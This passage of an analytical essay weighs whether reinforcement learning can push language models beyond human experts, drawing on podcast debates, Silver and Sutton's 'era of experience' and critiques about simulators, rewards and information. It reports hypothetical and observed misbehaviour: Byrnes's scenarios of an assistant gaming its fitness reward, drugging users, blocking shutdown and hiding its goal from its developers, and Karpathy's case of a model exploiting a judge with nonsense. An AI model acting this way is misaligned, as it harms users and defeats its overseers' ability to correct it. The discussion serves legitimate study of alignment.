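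Scoring by outcomes avoids this, because no human standard limits how well a model can do. Douglas observed that long tasks are in some ways easier to judge than short ones, since one can check whether a website stays up or a business makes money. Machine-learning research is also easy to score this way, because much of it is judged by whether a number fell. But a very long attempt yields very little information, and the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn. Douglas also conceded that a model could pursue a goal as broad as making money online in a great many ways nobody wanted.

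Outcomes also take time. Douglas said progress in biology will depend partly on how fast cells grow, though he thought labs in many other fields could run enough experiments in parallel. Brown was less sure, because researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment. He also said that if a model thinks for three weeks, evaluating it takes at least three weeks. He called this probably the strongest argument for long timelines, with drug discovery as the obvious example.

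Another reply is economic. Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague at Anthropic, argued in the same interview that white-collar work is so valuable, and data about it so cheap by comparison, that companies will automate it within five years "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, and thought this would hold even if algorithms stopped improving. They may be right, but they are forecasting automation rather than a leap past human experts. One of the methods Douglas had in mind, pretraining on recordings of people's screens, is a form of imitation, and could produce models that do bookkeeping competently without discovering anything new about how to do it.

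The strong version of the forecast could still hold if skills learned through RL transfer to tasks the model wasn't trained on. Douglas compared the RL of 2025 to the days of GPT-2, when a model was good at little beyond what its developers had fine-tuned it for. By GPT-4, training on a wide enough range of text had produced a model that beat the specialised ones at their own tasks. He expected the same to happen with RL, and to be extremely obvious soon. As early evidence, he cited a version of Claude that used tools for inspecting another model's internals to find a flaw that Anthropic researchers had planted there. It had not been trained with RL for that task. Brown's example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports from online sources. A program can't easily check such reports, but the product was good and popular, and Brown called it an existence proof that models can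 succeed at tasks that are hard to check automatically.

Both examples show that the ability extends beyond problems with an answer key, but neither shows a model surpassing the best people at the task. The inspection job drew heavily on programming and experiment, where Claude had plenty of training, and the popularity of Deep Research doesn't show whether its skill carried over from other tasks or came from practice at research. Bricken himself said that one habit models acquire through RL, abandoning a failed approach and trying another, was not yet generalising incredibly well.

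Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by May 2026, including going through his receipts and email. Douglas thought it would, but not with a high degree of trust. He said a model would be able to by the end of 2026 if someone at a lab cared enough to train for it, which might take one person a month. Patel asked whether this meant that models still wouldn't be able to do things without explicit training, but he didn't get a clear answer. The condition also makes the forecast hard to test, since a model that is bad at taxes may only show that no lab trained it for them. Douglas was more definite about using a computer in general. He would be extremely surprised, and would lengthen his timelines, if agents were not even reasonably reliable at it by mid-2026, unless everyone had simply been working on software.

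### The debate of September 2026

Sixteen months later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, brought together three people who train models: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI that builds better AI. Patel asked them what the most likely technical explanation would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and neither war nor regulation was the reason.

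Millidge's answer was essentially that transfer would have failed. Models would be extremely good at everything people had turned into a benchmark or a training environment, but some persistent gap between simulation and reality would block the rest. He thought this unlikely, because RL was already generalising in practice. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He said models could already write far more code than a person but didn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because they had weak judgement and checked their own work poorly. O'Neill wondered whether the current recipe is a long way from the best possible learner.

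According to the journalist 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Schulman then noted that models had carried over ability from checkable tasks to less checkable ones, and that nobody had a good reason to expect this in advance. He had seen something similar in OpenAI's early days, when people wrongly suspected that predicting the next word would never lead to intelligence because the important parts of a text make up so little of it that noise would drown them out. This is probably the best available reply to doubts about transfer, but it relies on past results without explaining why transfer happens, and Schulman also said that such generalisation is very hard to predict.

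Patel's guests also tried to explain why RL had worked better than most people expected a year earlier. Millidge gave much of the credit to an earlier stage, in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimated that this stage takes the model about 80 percent of the way to its final level. RL then provides a clean signal because it depends only on whether the answer was right, whereas training on examples makes the model match every word of a solution, important or not. O'Neill added that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 percent to 90 percent, and that the average over dozens of tasks looks like steady progress.

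If Millidge's estimate is roughly right, RL in the narrow sense deserves less credit than the forecast gives it, although some of that synthetic reasoning presumably came from models that RL had already improved. On novelty, Schulman said that RL reduces variety, so models keep returning to the same themes and character names in their fiction. O'Neill, discussing how to keep updating a model after release, said that RL changes the weights very little. That protects older skills but limits how much new knowledge RL can add, which fits poorly with Douglas's confidence that enough RL will teach a model things no human knows.

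O'Neill also distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended research that changes the target. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, turned to predicting the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill sees that as an act of intuition that no existing objective would have rewarded. Schulman likewise expected that the last thing left to people would be deciding what we want. The strong version of the claim includes choosing research questions, an ability that even people who expect rapid progress think models lack.

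### What the forecasters predicted, and by when

Laskin said in 2024 that something like digital AGI, with both breadth and depth, was "three or so years away". He was thinking partly of Go, where DeepMind took months to do what experts had expected to take decades. He was also running a company whose plans depended on the forecast.

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and later joined Anthropic, extrapolates from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to the notes to *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he holds that this length doubles every three to four months, which points to agents that work alone for a full day by 2026 and to expert-level breadth by 2027. At that rate, the length would grow 8 to 16 times in a year, and a model that can handle one-hour tasks would reach a full working day in 9 to 12 months.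 The interview also covers move 37 and when AI might make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Steady progress can look like a leap when it passes human level. In the September debate, Patel pointed out that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen more or less steadily since the 1980s, yet experts went from always winning to never winning. How abrupt the change looks depends on how fast the ratings rise. As a program goes from 400 points below the best human player to 400 points above, its expected score against that player rises from about 9 percent to about 91 percent. At 100 points a year, that takes eight years. The chess argument therefore supports a forecast of a leap only if progress is also fast, which has to be shown with evidence like Schrittwieser's.

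Brown had learned to distrust his own caution. He once expected reasoning models to take a long time, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that they might not be so hard. In September 2026, Brown discussed that year's progress in mathematics on Patel's podcast. As the motto for the episode, *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) chose a line about never again being in a situation where "we underestimate the AI".

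| Forecaster and date | Prediction | By when | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskin, 2024 | Digital AGI, both broad and deep | About 2027 | Close to strong |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Software agents that do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Below the weak version |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Superhuman performance in sciences that allow a feedback loop | "Eventually" | Middle, without the speed |
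| Bricken and Douglas, May 2025 | Automated white-collar work, even without better algorithms | About 2030 | Broad, but not superhuman |
| Schrittwieser, October 2025 | A full day of independent work, then expert-level breadth | 2026, then 2027 | Broad, up to expert level |
| Schulman, September 2026 | Better than top experts at all intellectual work on a computer | 2029 to 2030 | Strong in level and breadth |
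| Millidge, September 2026 | The same, but later in fields that nobody spends computing power on | About 2031 | Strong in level and breadth |
| O'Neill, September 2026 | The same | 2031 to 2036 | Strong in level and breadth |

Most of the predictions with the nearest dates stop at the level of a competent or expert human, so those could come true without a leap. The three from September 2026 do go past expert level, but they cover only what AI will be able to do, not whether RL will be the cause. O'Neill thinks progress may need another invention as big as RL, and that models trained with current methods might not be able to find it.

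O'Neill and Schulman also disagree about how soon AI will speed up AI research. Schulman considers the field relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics, and he expects researchers to become ten times as productive within two years. O'Neill expects that to take five to ten years, because he thinks the main limit is his own ability to absorb results and decide which experiment to run next.

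## The "era of experience" thesis and the plan to start without human data

Laskin, Douglas and Brown all treat pretraining on human text as the step that finally made reinforcement learning useful outside games. David Silver and Richard Sutton see it more as a stage that AI has to outgrow. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicts that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the results. Both have since founded companies whose plans depart further from current language models than the paper did.

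### Why they think human data is running out

Silver and Sutton give two reasons why human data is not enough. The first is that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurements. The second is that human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that lie beyond what people currently understand.

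The point about content is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn from human data and then go beyond it. Mathematicians learn from existing mathematics and then prove new theorems. The argument needs the narrower claim that imitation by itself won't take a model beyond what people already know, which is how Silver and Sutton word it. Few people at the labs would disagree, since they are adding reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

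One way to stretch the supply of data is to have a program generate more. Silver and Sutton reply that a strong agent will quickly outstrip any fixed procedure for generating data. Under the update rule for language models, a model learns as little from a problem it solves on every attempt as from one it never solves. A fixed generator keeps producing problems of about the same difficulty, so a model that has mastered them stops learning, whereas AlphaZero's opponent always kept pace with it. But the argument only rules out fixed procedures, so it doesn't apply to a developer who uses each new model to write harder problems for the next one.

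Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof as early signs of the change, though both systems began with human data. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more.

### What the field lost after AlphaZero

Silver and Sutton call the years up to AlphaZero the era of simulation. Reinforcement learning mastered board games, video games and a few practical tasks such as cooling data centres, always with a simulator and a clear reward. AlphaZero kept improving with a larger network, more games and more time per move, and Silver and Sutton saw no obvious limit to this. But these agents never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Human text covers an enormous variety of tasks, so training on it offered a way around this, and most researchers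 moved to language models.

Silver and Sutton argue that the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself as researchers stopped needing several technical tools. Earlier agents learned a value function to estimate how well things were going, while chatbot developers asked people to rate the answers. Earlier agents also had to explore, but a model that has read how people do things already has sensible actions to try. A system that reasons in human terms also seemed to have less need of a learned model of its environment. These shortcuts worked very well, but they argue that each one tied the system more closely to what people already know.

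### Four changes

Little or nothing carries over from one chatbot conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a stream of experience that continues for months or years, so that they can correct themselves and take steps that bring benefits only much later. An agent looking for a new material, for instance, could study observations over a long period, run simulations and suggest experiments.

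Besides exchanging text with users, agents would operate a computer through the same interface as a person, run code, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robot arm in a laboratory. Coding agents already do a little of this when they run a program and see what happens.

The most important change for the comparison with AlphaZero is to *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an action. At present, an expert often judges an answer before anyone knows what it leads to. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who rates a cake from its recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. People can therefore supply grounded rewards, provided they report results instead of predicting them. Silver and Sutton think that prejudgement usually puts a hard ceiling on performance, because an agent can't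 discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Professionals scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked down move 37, but a reward based on the game's result would not have penalized it, because AlphaGo won.

They also expect agents to stop reasoning only in human terms. Human language is probably not the most efficient medium for computation, and a model that imitates human thought inherits its errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each stage by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could do the same with a *world model*, which predicts how its surroundings and its reward will respond to an action. AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of Go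 for this purpose, but the agent would have to learn its world model and keep correcting it.

### A reward for a health assistant

Almost anything measurable could serve as a grounded reward, including profit, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But an agent that pursued only one of these would be of little use to people with different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a second neural network that turns the available signals into a reward suited to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then be used to correct this network over time.

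They describe the scheme in words, and one way to write it in symbols is

$$\max_{\phi}\; U\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t f_\phi(o_t, g)\Big]$$

Here $o_t$ is everything the assistant observes at time $t$, from the sensors and conversation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The reward network $f$, with weights $\phi$, turns these into a number. On the right, the assistant, with weights $\theta$, learns to maximize the expected total of those numbers. On the left, the system adjusts $\phi$ so that the resulting assistant gets better feedback $U$ from the user. This is meant to let a small amount of human feedback steer a large amount of learning.

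Suppose the reward starts as one point for every 1,000 steps plus one point for every hour of sleep. The assistant finds that it can talk the user into an hour's walk late at night, which adds 6,000 steps but takes away an hour of sleep. The net gain is 5 points, so it keeps suggesting the walk. After a week the user is exhausted and complains. The system then raises the value of an hour's sleep from 1 point to 7. The walk now loses 1 point, so the assistant stops suggesting it.

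Even this good outcome depended on the user noticing the problem, connecting it with the assistant's advice instead of a bad week at work, and complaining before the walks did any lasting harm. Many important health problems are harder to notice. A diet that slowly damages the arteries can feel fine for 20 years, so the user has no reason to complain. The assistant may also learn to give agreeable advice instead of good advice because it gets better feedback. The reward would then depend on the kind of human judgement that grounded rewards were supposed to replace.

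Data is also scarce. AlphaZero learned from millions of games, while one user provides 365 nights of sleep a year, each affected by illness, work and noise from neighbours. Pooling data from many users would help with general advice, but less with the personal advice Silver and Sutton have in mind.

### The dispute over safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would increase some risks. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its developers could gradually correct a bad reward, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Gaining experience in the physical world also takes time, as in a drug trial,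 and this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment, meaning an AI with exactly the aims people intended.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the future of powerful AI, but strongly disagrees that they have the outline of a way to control them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes asks what a very capable assistant would do to maximise a reward for the user's fitness. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the assistant could drug the user. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the user has a five-year goal of learning Spanish, the best way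 to maximise the reward might be to steal money for tutors or bribe the examiner. Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for cases where an agent does what the reward measures instead of what its designers wanted.

The second level of the scheme doesn't reassure him. He imagines it as a system that chooses the weights on, say, 100 real-world signals. If every possible weighting would lead a powerful agent to behave badly, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help. Including the user's happiness or distress among the signals only gives the agent a reason to manipulate those as well.

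In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that a system with the overall goal of human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and change course, though he says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write down a reward that would produce that goal. He also thinks gradual correction will eventually stop working. Developers currently train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change something if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects an agent that is good enough at planning to foresee this and work around it, perhaps by hiding its goal until nobody can stop it.

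The disagreement is largely about whether correction will still work once an agent is capable enough to resist it. Silver and Sutton give no reason to think it will. But Byrnes supports the claim that *every* available reward is dangerous with examples rather than a general proof, and he believes a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found it. Evidence from current models won't easily settle the matter. In the comments on the post, Byrnes said he expected ordinary debugging to fix the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3, and that his argument was about later systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role.

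Byrnes thinks that when today's chatbots seem kind, they mostly are, because they learned their behaviour from human writing. A system that starts without human data would not be limited by that writing, but it would also not learn kind behaviour from it.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for the era of experience. The labs could read this as encouragement to give their current language models longer tasks and better rewards, but Silver chose to start again without human data.

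Silver's London company dates from November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest ever seed round, at a valuation of about $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the investors.

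In a June announcement with Google Cloud (2026), which is supplying much of its computing power, the company said it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills and without relying on human data. It expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then go beyond them. Silver told Nvidia, another partner, that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans know, and that the harder problem was building systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. Nvidia adds that the training will use forms of experience quite unlike human language, and may need new network designs and algorithms. This differs from the paper's claim that the foundation already exists.

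Nvidia also describes models that learn through simulation as well as experience. This revives a difficulty that Silver and Sutton identified, which is that agents trained in simulators had never succeeded in open-ended reality. Simulation would also weaken one of their safety arguments, because simulated experience isn't limited by the pace of the physical world. The company's recent hires have plenty of background in such work. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will lead the science team, worked on groups of agents that learned to cooperate and compete inside video games.

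Ineffable appears to have shown no results as of December 2026. In June, Stanciuc (2026) described it in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* as a company with "grand ambitions and no product". Later that summer, FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score. FutureSearch's median forecast for the first public result was February 2028. It put the chance that this result would come from games or simulated environments at 33 percent, and the chance of no public result by the end of 2028 at 23 percent. A year without results is weak evidence about whether the approach will work, but for now the case for it rests on argument and on Silver's earlier successes.

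### Oak Lab and the "big world" hypothesis

Sutton has left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto with a former student, Khurram Javed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Oak Lab doesn't appear to have announced any funding or results. But in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with partners at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton mentioned that he had talked to them about investing.

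In the same interview, Sutton and Javed explained their "big world" hypothesis that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Sutton argues that this must be true because the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. An agent therefore can't know everything it might need and has to rely on approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it must keep learning for as long as it acts. Language models stop updating their weights after training, and Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects expert ability from such a system.

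The hypothesis also leads them to reject synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, someone would first have to understand the problem well enough to write a suitable data generator, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expert. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some of the newest self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and fixed them whenever they didn't match real driving. He accepts simulation but wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

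This reply describes a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't make synthetic data a mistake today. If companies can hire engineers to build simulators for the most valuable kinds of work, the method will improve models a great deal before the size of the world becomes the main obstacle. Bricken made much the same economic argument about white-collar jobs.

Sutton had already outlined a design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Every part of the system learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. The system keeps forming more abstract ideas by picking out useful features of its experience, setting itself the task of bringing each one about, and learning to predict what will happen when it does. To build this, researchers would have to overcome catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new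 ones. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable", but The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* also quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. That is hard to reconcile with the foundation he and Silver described as sufficient in 2025.

### Whether to start from scratch

The big world hypothesis is an argument for continual learning, but it doesn't require a system to start with no knowledge. Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it conflicts with learning only in practice, because researchers who are attached to human knowledge tend to neglect learning. He expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copies keep learning, rather than train each new robot from scratch. Of the two founders, only Silver is committed to using no human data.

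Dwarkesh Patel's reply to this camp is that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, and that human data is a useful place to start even if later systems manage without it. The mathematics supports the first part. Take the update rule for language models, let the attempt be a passage that a person wrote, and set its weight $R_i - b$ to 1. What remains is

$$\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

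which is exactly the direction of the pretraining update. Pretraining therefore works like reinforcement learning in which somebody else made every attempt and every attempt counted as a success. Those two differences are the ones Silver and Sutton care about, but they don't prevent a developer from beginning with one method and moving gradually to the other.

Karpathy points out that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared it, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. This is a good argument for giving a system some kind of head start, but less clearly one for using human text, because evolution produced the zebra's abilities without any examples to copy. Silver could accept the comparison and conclude that his superlearner will have to acquire what evolution gives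 an animal as well as what the animal learns in its lifetime, which makes the project look harder but not impossible.

The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland has pointed out a pattern that supports Silver's view, in which systems that began with human data have later lost to systems that began without it. The obvious example is AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better algorithm. Its developers' fairer comparison, between identical networks, tested self-play against imitation alone. The comparison did not include imitation followed by self-play, which is closer to what the labs are doing, so it doesn't show that starting with human data does any harm in the long run. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. AlphaStar, on which three of Ineffable's new co-founders worked with Silver, first learned from recordings of human games.

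Douglas's point about the missing first rung is a more basic objection. In Go, even random play produces a winner to reinforce, but a language model with random weights is very unlikely to produce a correct answer. If it chooses among 50,000 tokens at each step and the only correct answer is 20 tokens long, its chance of producing that answer is about 1 in $10^{94}$. Ineffable plans to begin with motor skills instead of written answers, which is sensible because even random movements have effects that an agent can learn from. It would then need a series of simulated tasks leading from motor skills to language and mathematics, each within reach of a system that had mastered the one before. The company has not described such a series.

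## The objections: simulators, rewards, information and search

Ineffable's missing series of simulated tasks is one example of a wider objection, that AlphaZero had advantages a language model will mostly have to do without. Critics disagree about whether the most important advantage was the exact rules of the game, the automatic score, the amount a program can learn from each result, or tree search. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others, and they don't all apply to the same version of the forecast.

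### Simulators

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, argues that Go is much simpler to act in than the wider world. A Go program sees the whole position, and the rules never change. In the wider world, an agent knows only part of the situation, has a large, untidy set of actions to choose from, and often can't predict what an action will lead to. Graepel made this point in an article for MIT Technology Review, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) ("AlphaGo author: ten years on, LLMs still haven't learned the essence of that game's 'divine move'").

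To be useful for RL, a simulator has to be fast, accurate and easy to reset. AlphaZero finished 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. If a business plan takes a year to succeed or fail, a company trying 1,000 plans at a time would need 21,000 years to see as many results. Drug trials have the same problem, and running more in parallel only helps if there are enough patients.

Switching to a faster, less accurate simulator creates another problem, because a system that searches for the best result will also find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good, and that a simulator's profit estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. On average, the simulator will overestimate the profit from the plan it ranks highest by about $32 million. The overestimate grows as the system searches more plans, reaching about $49 million with a million plans. AlphaZero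 didn't have this problem in Go because it simulated games using the actual rules, which contain no errors.

Resetting means going back to the same situation and trying something else. AlphaZero's search did this 800 times before every move. The RL that developers use on language models only needs to restart the same problem from the beginning, so that the average reward over several attempts can serve as the baseline in the update rule. But even that is often impossible outside a computer. A patient can't go back to never having taken a drug, and a company can launch its first product only once. If the product does well, nobody can say for certain whether the company had a good plan or launched in a good year.

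The reply is that much valuable work already happens inside computers, where all this is easy. A developer can copy a software project, let the model change it, run the tests and throw the copy away. Formal proof, in which mathematicians write every step in a language that a program can check, is as exact as Go. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, gives the example of making a program run faster, where the reward is clear and a model could in theory keep improving for a very long time. The tests still have to catch programs that are faster only because they skip a rare case. Writing at the end of 2025, Sanfilippo thought language models had not yet had their move 37, but saw no reason to rule one out.

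For other kinds of work, developers can build environments, such as imitations of websites and office software. Karpathy's experience suggests that an agent sometimes also needs to start from a language model. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that OpenAI's early focus on games was a misstep, and that he had never seen how games would lead to general intelligence. His own project at OpenAI, part of an effort called Universe, was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It came far too early, because an agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward. Developers now successfully train the same kind of agent on top of a language model.

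So the simulator objection leaves the weak and middle versions of the forecast mostly intact. It has more force against the strong version, which depends heavily on the quality of the built environments. Developers can simulate a spreadsheet program nearly perfectly, but to simulate a company they also have to simulate its customers. A model that learns to sell to simulated customers may mainly learn how the developers expected customers to behave.

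### Rewards

A simulator shows what happens next, but someone still has to judge whether the result is good. In Go, the rules determine both the next position and the winner. No program can reliably judge how well a legal opinion or a research plan turned out, even if the consequences are visible.

Even in Go, automatic scoring took some work. Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human players usually end a game by agreeing which stones can't avoid capture. A program can't rely on this, so Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count stones and surrounded points mechanically. If the game stops too early, these rules can award points for a group that any experienced player would call dead. That does little harm, because the opponent can play on and capture it. People can therefore turn a judgement into an exact score, but in Go this was possible because a few more moves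 would settle any dispute. Two lawyers who disagree about a legal opinion have no comparable way to settle it except going to court.

The usual substitute is a reward model acting as judge, which has the exploitable errors that Laskin warned about. Karpathy described a case in which a model was trained against such a judge on mathematics problems. Its scores suddenly jumped to the maximum, as if it had solved every problem, but its answers began sensibly and then turned into nonsense like "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text, so its scores there were close to arbitrary, and training pushed the model toward nonsense that happened to score highly. Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said the new judge will have endless other errors that a model can exploit.

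Trainers have a standard defence. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. If training then finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of an answer $y$ becomes

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for the answer, $R(y)$ is the judge's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that 99 percent of the starting model's answers are mediocre and score 0.4, while 1 percent are good and score 0.9. One in a million is nonsense that the judge wrongly scores 1.0. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, more than 99 percent of the answers after training are good, and fewer than one in 1,000 are nonsense. With the same judge but a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, which lets training move the model further from its starting point, more than two-thirds are nonsense.

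This defence can also suppress the discoveries that the forecast depends on. If the nonsense in the example were instead a brilliant answer that also started at one in a million and scored 1.0, the mathematics would be identical, so a penalty strong enough to keep the nonsense rare would keep the brilliant answer rare too. A developer who wants a language model to find its own move 37 has to let training move far from the starting model, which is safe only if the score is still right there. A proof checker's score is still right, but a judge that learned from human ratings is most reliable on the kind of work that people have already rated.

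The example with $\beta = 0.05$ shows that an imperfect judge can still make a mediocre model consistently good, as long as somebody stops optimizing in time. Douglas's criteria written by doctors probably work in much the same way. Better judges can also run code, look up sources or check one claim at a time, so less nonsense gets past them. Experiments will have to show how much this helps in practice. But judged rewards are a weaker argument for a leap than for competent work in many more fields.

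### Information

Even a perfect score gives a model very little information. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may work on a problem for a long time and learn only whether its answer was right or wrong, and training applies that result equally to every token. A person who has solved a hard problem goes back over it and works out which parts went well. Karpathy said language models had nothing like this, and he doubts that people use reinforcement learning much, except for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

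The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on the problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the toss of a fair coin. It carries less if the result is predictable. When a model succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt provides on average

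$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 1/100$, a success is big news and carries about 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in 100 attempts. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits, because everyone expected it. The average is 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides no more than an attempt of ten.

| Success rate | Most an attempt can teach, in bits | The same per token, for an attempt of 10,000 tokens |
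|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00000015 |

Ord compares this with pretraining, where every token provides feedback on the model's prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model can predict text fairly well, each token still provides about 3 bits of information. That is 30,000 times as much per token as RL can provide when each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, which Ord considers a reasonable figure for the first reasoning models. For agents that write a million tokens before anyone knows whether they succeeded, the ratio is about three million, and the trend towards longer tasks is increasing it.

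These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and the limit for pretraining may be far above what models retain. Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against rough figures for GPT-4, whose weights could store about 3 bits for every token of its training data. In the Karpathy interview, Patel made the same calculation for a version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, and got 0.07 bits per token. With Patel's figure, the advantage of pretraining over a 10,000-token attempt falls from 30,000 times to about 700. The gap is still big, but its size depends a good deal on which model one picks.

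Much of the information in pretraining data is also useless. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. But it is nearly always useful to know whether the model solved the problem.

#### What AlphaZero got from each game

AlphaZero's results were just as uninformative, since a game of Go also ends in a win or a loss. The search made the difference by giving the network a corrected set of move probabilities at every turn. Even if the search only picked one move out of 250, it would provide up to 8 bits per turn, so a game of 150 moves could provide up to 1,200 bits on top of the single bit from the result. A language model may have to work out which of several hundred thousand tokens led to the right answer, according to the description of Jang's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

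AlphaZero needed a lot of computation to get those extra bits, though. At 800 simulations a move, a game of 150 moves takes roughly 120,000 runs of the network. The search targets therefore provide at most 0.01 bits per run, and the result alone provides less than 0.00001. That is less than the 0.0001 bits per token that a language model can get from its reward, although AlphaZero's network was also far smaller, so each run took much less computation. The comparison partly supports the critics, because search made each game about a thousand times as informative and language models have no standard equivalent. But it also shows that a system can become superhuman with very little information from its reward if something else adds to it.

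#### How small signals add up

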